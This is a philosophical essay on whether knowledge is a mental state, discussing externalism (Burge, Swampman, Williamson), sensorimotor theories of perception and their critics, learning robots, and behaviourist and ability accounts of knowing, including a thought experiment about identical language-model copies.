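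In Burge's example, a man who has had arthritis for years comes to think that it has spread to his thigh. He is wrong, because arthritis is inflammation of the joints. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body and sensations, growing up among people who also use the word "arthritis" for other ailments, including the one in his thigh. The two cases differ only in how other people use the word, but in the second he is right when he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", so he does not have the false belief that he has in the first.

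In 1987 Donald Davidson published an example that varies only a thinker's past. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It destroys Davidson and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and carries on writing his philosophy papers, and nobody notices the difference. Davidson nevertheless held that Swampman does not recognise the friends, since he has never met them, means nothing by the sounds he makes, and has no thoughts.

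The last claim is hard to accept. A functionalist who defines beliefs by their present causal role would say that Swampman has beliefs from the start. But knowledge may depend on history even if belief does not. If Swampman believes that Koraku-en is in Okayama, his belief is true by an enormous coincidence, because neither the garden nor anyone's report of it helped produce the belief. This takes far more luck than William needed for his coin to land tails, as he felt sure it would.

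All these examples are consistent with strong supervenience, provided that the base includes the right relations to things outside, such as past contact with H2O. Some internalists still resist the examples, arguing that our ordinary descriptions of beliefs mix the inner with the outer, and that people in our world and in the world without tigers share underlying states with narrow content. Williamson objects that nobody has explained what it takes for two people who are not exact duplicates to share a narrow content, or for one person to keep the same narrow content for five minutes while other things in his head change. This is a serious gap in the theory, but it doesn't show that the theory is false.

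### Is knowing a mental state?

Internalists can say that knowing is only partly a state of mind. On this view, the mental part of knowing that it is raining is the belief. The rain is not mental, and neither is anything else outside the head that helps turn the belief into knowledge. They can compare knowing to being a widow, which is not a state of mind. A woman whose husband dies at sea becomes a widow at that moment, though she may not hear of it for weeks.

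Magnus and Cohen (2003) set out the reasoning behind this answer in *Williamson on Knowledge and Psychological Explanation*. We explain what people do by citing the states that cause it, and a cause has to be where its effect begins, which for a deliberate movement is inside the head. They quote Colin McGinn, who wrote, "Causation is the same with brains and minds as it is with billiard balls". Rain can make a man pick up his umbrella only through something inside him, and his belief that it is raining seems to be enough.

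But if Putnam and Burge are right, the belief that there are tigers is also wide, meaning that it depends partly on things outside the believer's head. An internalist who excludes knowledge from the mind just because it is wide must exclude this belief as well. Internalists usually respond by dividing belief too, into a representation in the head and the fact that the representation means what it does, and saying that the representation does the causing.

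Williamson thinks dividing knowledge up like this is a mistake. In *Is Knowing a State of Mind?* (1995) and in *A State of Mind* (2000), the first chapter of *Knowledge and Its Limits*, he holds that knowing is a mental state in its own right. He means that there is a mental state a person is in if and only if they know, for example, that it is raining.

Timothy Williamson argues that we learn what a mental state is from examples, and that knowing is one of them. It would be strange to count fearing as a mental state but not regretting, or imagining but not remembering. Regretting and remembering are factive, as knowing is, meaning that a person can regret or remember that something happened only if it did. Anyone who wants to exclude factive states therefore needs a good reason.

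People can be wrong about states that everyone accepts as mental. Someone may think he doesn't care who wins a match, then discover from his disappointment that he had been hoping for one side. People can also be wrong about whether they know something, which is perhaps why some don't count knowing as a mental state. Williamson describes a well-informed citizen who has not yet heard that Abraham Lincoln has been assassinated. The citizen used to know that Lincoln was President. He no longer knows it, and he can't tell that anything has changed.

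Williamson agrees that believing truly is not a mental state, since it is just a belief plus a fact. He thinks knowing and believing are both mental states, even though believing truly comes between them, in that knowing implies believing truly, which implies believing. He compares believing truly to being a triangle whose sides look equal to the naked eye. That property comes between being an equilateral triangle and being a triangle, which are both geometrical properties, but it isn't geometrical because it depends on human eyesight.

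He also does not think there must be something we can add to true belief to get knowledge. Everything red is coloured, but the only thing we could add to being coloured to get red is being red. He takes the long run of failed attempts to repair the definition of knowledge after Gettier as a sign that knowledge is like this. Instead of defining knowing, he characterises it as the most general factive mental state, the one a person is in whenever they see or remember that something is so.

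If Williamson is right, one argument for scepticism fails. The sceptic says that the men in the good case and the bad case are in the same mental state, so if the man in the bad case does not know that it is raining, neither does the man in the good case. Williamson can reply that their mental states differ, although the man in the bad case cannot tell that they do.

The drawback of this view is that distant events can change a person's state of mind. It implies that the citizen's state of mind changed when Lincoln died, before any news could reach him. *Knowledge as a (non-factive) mental state* calls this an unusually severe version of externalism about the mind, and an internalist will say that the citizen changed no more than the widow did. I don't think Williamson's examples refute this objection, but they show that the usual reasons for denying that knowledge is a mental state are weak.

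### Can knowing be split into an inner and an outer condition?

Magnus and Cohen also examine a more formal argument from Williamson's *Knowledge and Its Limits*. His examples include tigers, but the argument works equally well with a garden. Mika's friends Ken and Yuki both tell her, correctly, that Koraku-en is in Okayama. One of them has been there and the other is guessing. Mika believes one friend and ignores the other.

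| Case | Whose word Mika takes | Who has been to the garden | Does Mika know where it is? |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | Ken's | Ken | Yes |
| β | Yuki's | Yuki | Yes |
| γ | Ken's | Yuki | No |

Inside Mika, γ is just like α. Outside her, γ is just like β. Now suppose that knowing where the garden is consists of a narrow condition N and a separate condition B on the surroundings:

K ↔ N ∧ B

Mika knows in α, so N holds in α and therefore also in γ. She knows in β, so B holds in β and therefore also in γ. If knowing consisted of N and B together, she would know in γ, but there she is relying on a guess. Knowing is therefore not equivalent to any such pair of conditions, and Williamson calls a state like this prime.

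Magnus and Cohen reply that internalists never needed the two conditions to be separate. On the theory of belief they defend, the outer condition is about the very representation that the inner condition picks out. The same move works for Mika. Let T(x) mean that she takes x's word, and G(x) that x has been to the garden:

K ↔ ∃x [T(x) ∧ G(x)]

The condition is that someone whose word she takes has been to the garden. In γ she takes Ken's word, but the person who has been there is Yuki, so the condition fails and she does not know. This is not a general definition of knowledge, but it gets all three cases right, and it has an inner part (whose word she takes) and an outer part (who has been to the garden). Primeness therefore does not show that knowledge has no inner part. According to Magnus and Cohen, Williamson admits that his argument does not apply to accounts whose parts are linked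 in this way. He doubts that the inner parts can explain what people do.

### The burglar who searches all night

A burglar ransacks a house all night, even though the risk of being caught grows the longer he stays. Williamson suggests that he stays because he knew, when he entered, that there was a diamond in the house. A true belief that there was one would explain his persistence less well, because it could depend on a false premise in a way that knowledge does not. If someone had told him that there was a diamond under the bed, when the only diamond was in a drawer, his belief that there was a diamond in the house would have been true, but he would probably have given up after looking under the bed.

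Let A be the burglar's searching all night, K his knowing about the diamond when he enters, and B′ his believing it truly without knowing it. Williamson's claim requires that

Pr(A | K) > Pr(A | B′)

Magnus and Cohen think the first probability would have to be much greater than the second to justify adding knowledge to psychology, and they see no way to tell whether it is. They also suggest that a true belief that will survive scrutiny explains the search just as well. Williamson gives a similar example, in which a visitor knocks while you pretend to be out. He says the visitor is more likely to take offence if he knows you are in. Magnus and Cohen reply that the visitor will be just as cross if he only has a true belief that holds up when he thinks it over.

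In *Persistent burglars and knocks on doors*, Logins answers that this phrase could mean two things. If it means a stubborn belief, it leaves out the many burglars who know about the diamond without being stubborn. If it means a belief that would survive whatever further inquiry revealed, it may just be knowledge. Magnus and Cohen insist that they can describe such a belief without mentioning knowledge. They add that knowledge does not always last either, since the visitor might know that you are in and then forget.

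Bernard Molyneux objected in 2007 that the burglar would have searched just as hard if someone had removed the diamond shortly before he arrived. In that case he would not have known that the diamond was there, so the actual burglar's knowledge seems to add nothing to the explanation of his search. Logins replies that knowledge can explain this search without explaining every similar one. That is fair, but it does not explain why two burglars who behave alike, for what look like the same reasons, should need different explanations.

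In 2018 Jens Kipper argued that a burglar's all-night search for a diamond correlates more strongly with a continuous belief that the diamond is in the house than with knowledge that it is. He said this holds whether the burglar has the knowledge only on entering or keeps it throughout. Logins objects that a correlation between simultaneous events does not show that one causes the other. Logins's afternoon walk around the office correlates with his digesting lunch, but digestion doesn't make him walk. The comparison is a little unfair, because the burglar's belief plausibly does keep him searching.

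An observer who could learn only one thing about the burglar as he climbed through the window would do well to find out whether he knew about the diamond. That would give some indication of how he came to believe in it, and so of how easily he would give up. If the observer could follow the burglar's thoughts through the night, however, tracking his beliefs would be a better way to predict what he would do. The burglar case therefore supports the usefulness of knowledge in prediction more than it supports Williamson's claim that knowledge is a mental state in its own right. *Primeness, Internalism, Explanation* (2009) argues that knowing is a composite of what is inside the knower and what is outside, but still has a distinctive role in explaining behaviour.

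### What children and monkeys keep track of

*Knowledge before belief* (Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues, 2020) argues that children understand knowledge before they understand belief. One might expect the opposite order if knowledge were belief with several things added. Williamson, whose own view the evidence would support, summarises it as showing that people distinguish knowledge from ignorance earlier in life, and faster, than they distinguish true belief from error. He says other primates make the first distinction but not the second.

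He describes a 2019 study of rhesus macaques by Horschler, Santos and MacLean. A monkey watched a person see a piece of fruit go into one of two boxes. Then, while the person's view was blocked, the fruit came out of its box and went back in, or the box only opened and closed. The person then reached for one of the boxes. Monkeys tend to look longer at what surprises them. When the box had only opened and closed, they looked longer if the person reached for the wrong box, but when the fruit had moved, they did not. A second experiment, with more monkeys and a different object, gave the same result.

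In both conditions the person has a true belief about where the fruit is, so monkeys that tracked true belief should have reacted the same way to both. Williamson concludes that the monkeys stop treating the person as knowing where the fruit is once it has moved unseen, which would mean that they respond correctly to a Gettier case. The experimenters are more cautious, and say only that the monkeys track whether the person is "aware" of the fruit.

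Other researchers replied to Phillips and colleagues in published commentaries. Westra, in *Why is knowledge faster than (true) belief?*, accepts that people attribute knowledge faster than belief but says that Phillips and colleagues do not explain why. Williamson suggests this is because an animal can often see that a bush hides an apple from a rival, and so can tell that the rival does not know about the apple, while the rival's beliefs are harder to make out. Nagel (2020), in *The distinctive character of knowledge*, notes that anyone who knows something also believes it truly, so it is hard to say whether an observer attributes an action to knowledge or to true belief. Bender and Gatewood doubt that knowledge and belief are as distinct as Phillips and colleagues assume, and think that culture and language shape the relation between them.

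Even if the evidence holds up, it concerns how people and animals think about one another's minds, and that way of thinking could be a convenient simplification. Williamson himself allows that a scientific theory of knowledge might classify things differently. *How relevant to the psychology of mindreading is knowledge-first epistemology?*, published by Cognition and Culture, raises another doubt about whether failing to know a fact is a mental state, since a stone fails to know where the fruit is but has no mental states.

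### Two copies of one model

In a thought experiment, two copies of a language model with identical weights run in two possible worlds that were exactly alike until an hour ago. Someone asks each copy whether Okayama Castle is still standing. The random draws that help pick each word also match, so both copies do the same calculations and answer yes. The castle is standing in one world, but in the other a fire has just destroyed it, and no news of the fire has reached the model.

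The second copy does not know that the castle is standing, because the castle is not standing. Both copies have the same weights, inputs and calculations, so an engineer with complete print-outs of both would find no difference between them. If the first copy does know, its knowledge therefore does not supervene on these.

The engineer could still learn a lot from the print-outs. They might show that the model answers yes to almost any question of this form, in which case most philosophers would deny that either copy knows. Or they might show a stable internal state that also affects what the model recommends to tourists, which is better evidence of something like a belief. But the engineer has to check the castle to find out whether the belief is true.

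The engineer also has to check where the training text came from. In a third world, the castle is standing and the model learned from identical text, but a novelist made up everything in it about Okayama Castle and happened to be right. The model has the same weights and its answer is true, yet it still does not seem to know, because nothing connects its answer to the castle. The word "castle" in its answer may not even refer to the real castle.

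A copied model matches the original because someone copied its weights, whereas Swampman matches Davidson by coincidence. Swampman's counterpart would be a file of random numbers that happened to match every weight. The original got its weights by training on text, usually written by people who had seen the castle or heard about it from others. The copy is therefore connected to the castle through the original, as a reprinted chart is connected to the coast that the surveyors measured. Someone who thinks history matters because it links a state to what the state is about should accept that the copy inherits this link. Most people who think history fixes a state's function should accept this too, since developers copy the weights because of what they did in the original.

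A copy of a model does not inherit all of the original's history. If the original talked to a user yesterday, a copy made today has never talked to that user. With a transcript, it could at best know that the conversation took place. Two copies can also have numerically identical states that are about different things. If one user types "I live next to the garden" to one copy and another user types the same sentence to the other, the copies' representations of the speaker are about different people.

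## The claim that perception consists in sensorimotor knowledge

A language model's only connection to Okayama Castle is through text. A visitor to the castle can walk round it, look up at the roof, and go closer to read a sign. Some philosophers think this difference goes very deep, because they take perceiving to be a way of moving about and exploring. The psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë set out the best-known theory of this kind. (Noë later argued, with Goddu and Thompson, that language models know nothing.)

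O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, propose that seeing is an activity, and that its character comes from how the activity proceeds. They criticize brain science, where most researchers assume that people see because their brains build an internal representation of the scene. Even if someone discovered that certain brain cells fire together, 40 to 70 times a second, whenever a person consciously sees something, we could still ask why firing together should produce the experience of seeing. O'Regan and Noë therefore propose to stop looking for something in the brain that generates the experience.

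### Sensorimotor contingencies

A sensorimotor contingency is a regular way in which sensory input changes as the perceiver moves. O'Regan and Noë imagine engineers who are steering an underwater vessel around the wreck of the Titanic when a sea monster mixes up the cables. The engineers no longer know which screens and dials go with which cameras and arms, but they can work it out by pressing buttons and watching what changes. O'Regan and Noë think the brain is in a similar position. Nothing about a nerve signal in itself makes it a signal of sight rather than of sound, so the difference must lie in how the signals change with movement. O’Regan, Myin and Noë (2005), in *Skill, corporality and alerting capacity in an account of sensory consciousness*, give some examples:

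| Movement | Effect on seeing | Effect on hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Blinking | Large change | None |
| Moving the eyes | The image slides across the retina | None |
| Turning the head | The image moves somewhat | Timing and loudness come to differ between the ears |
| Moving forward | The image expands | The sound gets louder in both ears |

Besides these contingencies, which come from the sense organs, there are others that come from the objects. When someone tilts a round coin, it projects an ellipse onto the retina. This astonished one patient who was born blind with cataracts and later gained his sight. Someone who closes a hand around the coin feels no such change. O'Regan and Noë identify the visual quality of a shape with the full set of distortions it would undergo if it or the viewer moved.

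Their account of straight lines shows how a brain could make use of this. If the eye moves along a very long straight line, the line keeps stimulating the same receptors, so the signal stays the same, but it changes a lot if the eye moves off the line. This would be true even if the fibres of the optic nerve ran to the brain in a random order, because moving along the line would still leave the pattern of signals unchanged. A brain could therefore pick out straight lines without first reconstructing a picture of them. One can accept this part of the theory without accepting any of its claims about consciousness.

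O'Regan and colleagues give the example of holding a sponge. The person holding it has practical knowledge that it would give way if she squeezed it. To feel its softness, they say, is to know in this practical way that she is now exercising the skills that go with soft things. On their account, the feeling requires neither softness detectors in the fingertips nor a special quality in some brain process.

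They see this as a great advantage. If a certain brain process always accompanied the feeling of softness, we could imagine that it had accompanied hardness instead. But they think we cannot imagine going through the whole pattern of squeezing and yielding while feeling hardness. That may be true for someone with normal hands, but a mechanical gripper with a pressure sensor can go through the same pattern, and we can easily imagine that it feels nothing. The analysis might explain why soft things feel different from hard ones, given that they feel like something, without explaining why they feel like anything.

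O'Regan and colleagues try to explain this by saying that an input feels sensory to the extent that it has two measurable properties. "Corporality" is how far the input depends on the body's movements, and "alerting capacity" is how far sudden changes in it seize the organism's attention. A vase in full view has both, since its image shifts when the viewer moves and she will look round if it topples. A vase she merely knows to be in the next room has neither. This fits the difference between seeing and remembering quite well, but an engineer could give the gripper an alarm that interrupted all its other processing, and we would still doubt whether it felt anything.

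### What the missile knows

O'Regan and Noë define vision as exploration of the world "mediated by knowledge" of sensorimotor contingencies. They say this knowledge is practical, so it need not take the form of statements. Few people could describe how a curved surface distorts as their eyes move over it, but anyone who puts on glasses with a new prescription notices that the usual rules have changed. The perceiver must also be using the knowledge at the time, since everyone has many such skills that they aren't using.

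O'Regan and Noë illustrate mastery with a missile that tracks an aircraft. When the missile turns left, the image of the aircraft shifts to the right, and when the missile slows down, the image shrinks predictably. The guidance system has to allow for these changes to stay on target, so O'Regan and Noë say that it "knows all about" them (the quotation marks are theirs). If the system breaks, the camera still registers the aircraft, but the missile can no longer use the image properly. They add that mastery depends on what a system is for, since the same machinery in a fairground ride might need to lunge about in a way that would be useless in a missile.

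They don't think this mastery is enough for visual awareness. A driver deep in conversation steers and brakes correctly without noticing that the car in front is red. With respect to the colour, they say, he is no different from an automatic pilot. He becomes aware of it when he thinks about it, mentions it to his friend, or lets it affect a decision. On their account, an aware creature "(or a machine for that matter)" must exercise its mastery and use that exercise in thinking and planning. Awareness in this sense comes in degrees and is close to what Block calls access.

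This makes the theory hard to use as an explanation of knowing. It explains perceiving as a kind of knowing, so we need an account of this knowing that does not already assume a mind. The missile's mastery requires no mind, but most people would call it knowledge only as a figure of speech. The driver who remarks on the red car plainly does know something, but O'Regan and Noë account for the difference by adding thought and planning, which the theory doesn't explain.

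### Hutto's dilemma

Daniel Hutto is sympathetic to the idea that perceiving is an activity, but in *Knowing what?* (Hutto, 2005) he argues that calling it a *knowledgeable* activity creates problems however one understands the knowledge.

Suppose first that the brain knows rules. O'Regan and Noë write as if it does. They say, for instance, that if an object failed to vanish when it fell into the blind spot, the brain would have to "conclude" that it was hallucinating the object. But a brain would presumably have to represent a rule to draw a conclusion from it, and the theory was supposed to explain seeing without such representations. Gilbert Ryle, whom O'Regan and Noë cite as a predecessor, had warned against treating skills as knowledge of rules.

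The same thing happens when they describe what the person knows, rather than the brain. They say that to see an object as stationary is to know that it would shift one way on the retina if one's eyes moved left and the other way if they moved right, which sounds like knowing-that. When Hutto rewrites this as knowing-how, the claim becomes that people who see stationary objects know how to move their eyes to shift things on their retinas. It is hard to believe anyone has this skill. Hutto also thinks seeing is more like breathing than like tying shoelaces. He points out that someone who can tie shoelaces can show another person how, even if he can't put it into words, but that he could not show anybody how to see.

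Suppose instead that "knowledge" just means that the perceptual system is attuned to the contingencies, so that it responds to them reliably. A falling rock speeds up by 32 feet per second every second, but we don't say it has mastered the law of gravity, which only describes what the rock does. Hutto suspects that the laws of sensorimotor contingency likewise only describe what eyes and brains do.

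Hutto also uses the missile example against the theory. O'Regan and Noë concede that even a broken guidance system has "a kind of ineffectual mastery". Hutto asks why we shouldn't instead credit it with excellent mastery of whatever contingencies fit the path it actually takes. We can't tell from its movements alone that it is breaking the rules. We call it broken because we know what its makers wanted it to do, and Hutto thinks biological function can set a similar standard for eyes. But lungs also have a function, and they can fail to perform it without being ignorant of how to breathe. Once we have functions, talk of mastery seems to add nothing. Hutto concludes that the theory is implausibly strong if it requires real skill, and merely descriptive if it doesn't. He would reduce it to the claim that seeing is an activity of exploring the world, which he says hardly anyone would dispute.

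The comparison with breathing is probably the weakest step, because people do sometimes have to learn to see. Noë (2006), in *Précis of Action in Perception*, describes S.B., a man who had an operation to restore his sight. He saw only a blur where the surgeon's face was, and guessed that it was a face because a voice came from it. A month later he still didn't look round a room when he sat down in it. But learning may not be enough for knowledge. The immune system also improves with exposure to a disease, and a doctor who says that it "knows" measles doesn't mean that it literally has knowledge.

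### Replies to Hutto

One reply defends the word "knowledge". In *Concept Pluralism, Direct Perception, and the Fragility of Presence*, Noë explains that he and O'Regan chose it to stress that perceiving is continuous with thinking and planning. He now counts both concepts and sensorimotor skills as "skills of access", techniques for getting in touch with things. For example, a woman walking her dog shortens the leash when another dog comes near. She is using what she understands about dogs, though she doesn't stop to form a judgement. If Noë is right, Hutto was wrong to assume that knowledge must consist of represented rules.

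The dog-walker is a good example of understanding without deliberation, but she already has a mind, so the example doesn't show what a mindless thing would need in order to understand dogs. Noë himself holds that a creature without thought could not see. He therefore seems to want to describe how perceiving and understanding fit together, not to explain either in terms of something simpler. That is a reasonable project, but it would be little help to someone who wanted to test a robot.

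Other sensorimotor theorists say that perceivers exercise their mastery when they use it to plan and choose intentional actions. Someone who wants to find the castle gate knows that walking round the wall will bring it into view. She has mastered the ways exploring can reveal the castle, and she doesn't need to know anything about her retinas. This view doesn't require the odd skill Hutto describes, of moving images about on the retina. It also explains why a paralysed person might still see, since planning doesn't require moving.

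But intentions and plans are mental states, so this reply explains perceptual knowledge only if we already have an account of them. One could use "plan" in a weaker sense that covers the go-kart whose program works out its turns in advance and selects movements by what they will lead to. Yet if the go-kart qualifies, the theory has again picked out something that many people would hesitate to call knowledge. If it doesn't, the theory needs an account of what more intentional planning involves.

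Finally, one can accept Hutto's criticism and drop the appeal to knowledge. Loughlin recommends this "radical" version in *Sensorimotor knowledge and the radical alternative*. It holds that the character of an experience depends on how the body engages with the world, whether or not anyone knows anything about that engagement. This may be the better theory of perception, but it gives up the claim that perceiving is a kind of knowing, so it can't explain what knowing is.

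### What causes experience and what constitutes it

Noë claims that the ability to perceive is "constituted by" sensorimotor knowledge. He contrasts this with the view that moving helps us see only in the way that carrying a camera up a hill helps us take a photograph. The camera has to be there, but how it got there makes no difference to the picture.

Ned Block thinks the camera view is roughly right. In a 2005 review of Noë's book *Action in Perception*, he accused Noë of confusing what causes experience with what constitutes it. Block accepts that perceptual experience depends causally on movement, but says it does not follow that movement is part of the experience. Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, quote him as saying that the issue is the minimal supervenience base of an experience, meaning a set of facts that together suffice for the experience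 and none of which can be left out. Noë's theory includes the skilled, active body in this base, while Block holds that nothing outside the brain belongs in it.

Block's view implies that if the right brain state came about by any means, the experience would occur too. His example is a brain that forms by a chance collision of particles. He says this brain would have the same experience as his own, but its state would not represent the same things. So Block, like Davidson with Swampman, allows that what a state is about may depend on more than the brain. He could be right about experience even if perceptual knowledge depended on much more than the brain.

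Thompson and Cosmelli reply by asking what it would take to keep a brain working in a vat. The vat would need something like a skull, a fluid to carry away waste, and a supply of blood or a substitute. Blood flow rises and falls locally with neural activity, and the brain generates much of that activity itself, so no outside controller could set the supply in advance. The vat and the brain would have to regulate each other from moment to moment. Thompson and Cosmelli conclude that any vat that worked would be a substitute body. They also say that Block misread Noë, who aimed to explain perception, not to settle the metaphysics of its base.

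They make a good case that a brain needs something very like a body. Block can agree, because he distinguishes the brain activity that fixes which experience someone has from the background conditions that keep the brain going, and the body could be needed only as one of those conditions. The two sides disagree about whether the body also helps fix the experience, and the brain-in-a-vat thought experiment doesn't settle that.

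### Dreams and paralysis

People see things in dreams with their eyes shut, which would be impossible if experience consisted in actual exploration. O'Regan and colleagues answer that the dreamer only needs to be in the state he would be in if he were exploring. He implicitly and wrongly assumes that he would find more detail if he moved his eyes. Dreamers rarely check, but one way to find out that you are dreaming is to try to switch on the light and see whether your action has its usual effect.

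In *Discussion of J. Kevin O'Regan's "Why Red Doesn't Sound Like a Bell"* (O'Regan and Block, 2012), Block objects that this answer changes the theory from one about what perceivers do to one about what they suppose. He adds that his own dreams do not obey the usual laws anyway, since turning his head in a dream is as likely to reveal a different object as another side of the same one.

The answer also fits badly with the word "knowledge". If the dreamer supposes something false, he doesn't know it, because one can know only what is true. O'Regan and Noë might say that he keeps his practical skills in sleep, which is true, but he also has them in dreamless sleep. The dream seems to need a brain in a certain state, which fits Block's view. In his reply, O'Regan himself says that afterimages and hallucinations look real because brain systems are active in much the same way as in normal seeing.

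Block also asks which laws count. He cites an experiment by Mel Goodale and Kelly Murphy, who placed five rectangular blocks at positions 5 to 70 degrees from where people were looking and measured the gap between thumb and forefinger as people reached for them. At 70 degrees, the grip was about as accurate as at 5, but conscious discrimination was only about a tenth as good. Some laws that link vision to action therefore seem to make no difference to how clearly things look, and Block doubts that the theory's defenders can identify the ones that do without appealing to conscious experience. O'Regan answers that all the laws to which the brain is tuned count, and that being able to pick up a barely visible block is part of what peripheral vision is like. That is consistent, but someone who had never tried to pick up such a block would probably be surprised that he could.

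Paralysis provides another test of the theory. *Putting the Brakes on Enactive Perception* (Prinz, 2006) points out that people still perceive after spinal injuries, paralysis of the eye muscles, or the loss of motor cortex in Lou Gehrig's disease. Loughlin adds Ken Aizawa's case of a 74-year-old woman who was given anaesthesia and muscle-blocking drugs for an operation but was awake during it. She felt the incision in her abdomen and heard the surgeon say that the tumours were difficult to remove.

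These cases refute the claim that one must be moving to perceive. Noë makes a weaker claim, that what we perceive depends on what we do "or what we know how to do". Loughlin explains that a paralysed woman who learned long ago how sights and sounds change with movement still has that know-how, so the theory allows that she sees and hears. But he thinks this defence leaves the theory open to an objection. If she gained the know-how by moving and now sees without moving, Block can say that movement only caused her ability and that her brain now produces her sight.

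### Kittens, prisms and vision through the skin

In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein published the best-known experiment on movement and the development of vision. For three hours a day, they put each of ten pairs of kittens, most of which had lived in the dark until then, inside a striped drum. One kitten walked in a harness, and its movements carried the other round in a small basket, so both saw much the same stripes go past. Later, the kittens that had walked put out their paws when lowered towards a table, blinked at approaching objects, and avoided the deep side of a glass-covered drop. The kittens from the baskets did not, though they recovered within days once they could walk freely in the light.

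Seeing the stripes was evidently not enough, and the kittens had to produce the changes themselves. But this result concerns what causes vision to develop, not what vision consists in. Walking may have built the brain circuits that vision needs, and those circuits would then be enough on their own. The tests also measured what the kittens did, so a kitten that saw the drop clearly but had never learned to steer by sight might have failed them too.

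Noë puts more weight on experiments with distorting spectacles, because they don't impair the eyes or the light entering them. In the 1950s the psychologist Ivo Kohler had a subject wear prisms of 15 and 20 degrees. Whenever the man moved his head, walls seemed to slant, a truck to bend, and houses to topple. Noë calls this partial "experiential blindness". The man's retinas received sharp images, but he no longer understood how they would change as he moved. With practice, people who wear inverting spectacles come to see things the right way round again, and they are briefly disoriented again when they take the spectacles off.

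This is good evidence that the same retinal image can produce different experiences, depending on what someone has learned. A theory that the brain only copies the image would not predict this. The evidence is consistent with Block's theory, though, because weeks of practice presumably change the brain as well as the skill.

The same problem affects sensory substitution. In the late 1960s Paul Bach-y-Rita built a device that turned the picture from a video camera into a pattern of vibrations on a blind person's skin. A later version stimulates a 12-by-12 grid of points on the tongue. After training in which they move about with the camera, people report objects laid out in space around them and can judge their number, size and position. Noë explains this by saying that the vibrations now change with movement in much the way that visual input does. One blind woman who used a device that turns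 images into sounds said that she was seeing.

Andy Clark objects that movement may have been needed only to train the brain. Loughlin replies on behalf of the sensorimotor theorist, drawing on earlier work by Noë and Susan Hurley. The device mainly activates areas of the brain that normally serve touch, so someone who thinks that the brain alone fixes the experience has to explain why these areas now support something like vision. That is a fair demand, but training may change the activity within an area even if the area stays the same. It is also unclear how visual the experience is. Hutto notes that O'Regan and Noë say of a comparable echolocation device that it "obviously cannot provide visual experiences".

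To test the claim about constitution, an experimenter would have to keep someone's brain activity exactly the same while cutting or altering its connection with the moving body. If the experience changed, Block would be wrong. In practice, the altered connection would soon change the brain activity too. Even if someone managed to prevent that, the subject's reports would stay the same, because brain activity produces them. So it is hard to see how any experiment could detect a change in experience.

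### A robot that learns its own contingencies

In 2011 Alexander Maye and Andreas Engel described a way of controlling robots that follows the theory closely. Their program keeps a record of what the robot has done and what its sensors have registered. From this it estimates probabilities of the form

Pr(next reading | next movement, recent readings and movements)

Each estimate is a small sensorimotor contingency. For example, the robot's distance reading usually falls when it rolls forward. Maye and Engel first used the method in a simulation, where it led an agent to follow an object, and then in a real robot for perceiving objects. They later used the predictions for planning, so that the robot could choose a movement by its likely results.

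The robot has a better claim to knowledge than the missile. Engineers design a missile's responses in advance, while this robot learns from its own movements. If it predicts that the distance reading will fall and the reading stays the same, the prediction was wrong, and the robot can correct its estimate. Hutto's objection about the broken missile is therefore less troubling here, because the robot's predictions give it a standard it can fail to meet.

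But the estimates are stored numbers that represent how the robot's own movements change its sensor readings, so the robot has the kind of internal representation that O'Regan and Noë hoped to do without. If someone connected the program to a perfect simulation of a room with a box in it, it would end up with the same numbers and steer in the same way as in a real room, though there would be no box. A robot that uses such numbers to steer round a real box may well know how to avoid it, but it is much less clear whether the robot knows that there is a box in front of it.

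## Whether knowing can be defined by what a system does

A robot that steers round a real box every time invites a simple proposal: knowing where the box is consists in steering round it. Anyone can watch a robot steer, so this would save us from arguing about what goes on inside it. But the proposal can mean at least three things:

1. Knowing is behaviour. Mika's knowing where Koraku-en is consists in things she does, such as saying "Okayama" and boarding the right train.
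2. Knowing is a disposition to behave. It consists in what she would do if, say, someone asked her the way.
3. Knowing is an ability. It consists in what she can do, whether or not she ever would.

Hardly anyone has held the first claim in its plain form, because Mika still knows where the garden is when she is asleep. A crude reading of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which, comes closest to it. Block points out in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that if "intelligent" just means "passes the test", it is absurd to ask whether a machine that failed might still be intelligent.

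Behaviourists generally prefer the second claim, and many readers find it in Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle held that a glass's brittleness is just the fact that it breaks easily, not a cause of its breaking. On this view, to say that someone is in pain is to say what he would do in certain circumstances. But Ryle also called "believe" a tendency verb and "know" a capacity verb, which we use for people who can get things right. In this he anticipated the third claim as well.

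Two recent philosophers state the third claim. John Hyman argued in 1999 that someone who knows a fact is able to act, refrain from acting, believe something or want something with that fact as their reason, and that knowing the fact consists in this ability. Hetherington argues in *Knowledge as Potential for Action* that all knowing-that is a kind of knowing-how.

### Abilities first or facts first

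Hetherington's example is knowing that 58 + 68 = 126. Someone asked for the sum can notice herself calculating, accepting the result and asserting it, but however carefully she looks, she will not find a lasting belief behind these actions. He proposes that her knowledge is the bundle of abilities that the actions display. Knowing how to ride a bicycle is also a bundle of abilities, but those abilities are not for conveying a truth. The account also covers knowledge of things a person has not consciously noted. A man who looks at a barn without thinking about its red roof knows that the roof is red if he could picture or describe the colour when asked.

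On this view, a person can know something without believing it. Hetherington discusses a variant of Albert's quiz in which Kate panics in an exam and writes down the right date with no confidence. He says she knows the date but can do less with it than someone who also believes it. For instance, she might not have answered if the exam hadn't forced her to.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued the reverse in *Knowing How* (2001), claiming that all knowing-how is knowing-that. Philosophers call this view intellectualism. On this view, a woman knows how to swim if she knows, of some way of swimming, that she could swim that way. If they are right, Hetherington cannot use know-how to explain knowledge of facts, because know-how is itself knowledge of facts.

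An obvious objection is that someone can know the relevant facts about a task and still be unable to do it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, an instructor points to a swimmer and truly tells a learner, "That is a way in which you could swim too". The learner now knows this but still cannot swim. Intellectualists usually answer that she must grasp the way of swimming under a "practical mode of presentation", which pointing at a swimmer does not give her. Critics find this obscure, and some suspect that it presupposes the know-how it is meant to explain. Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify it by comparing such a grasp to a computer program, which breaks a task down into steps that the system can already execute. But on her version, anyone who grasps a task practically is able to perform it, which brings intellectualism closer to the view that know-how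 is an ability.

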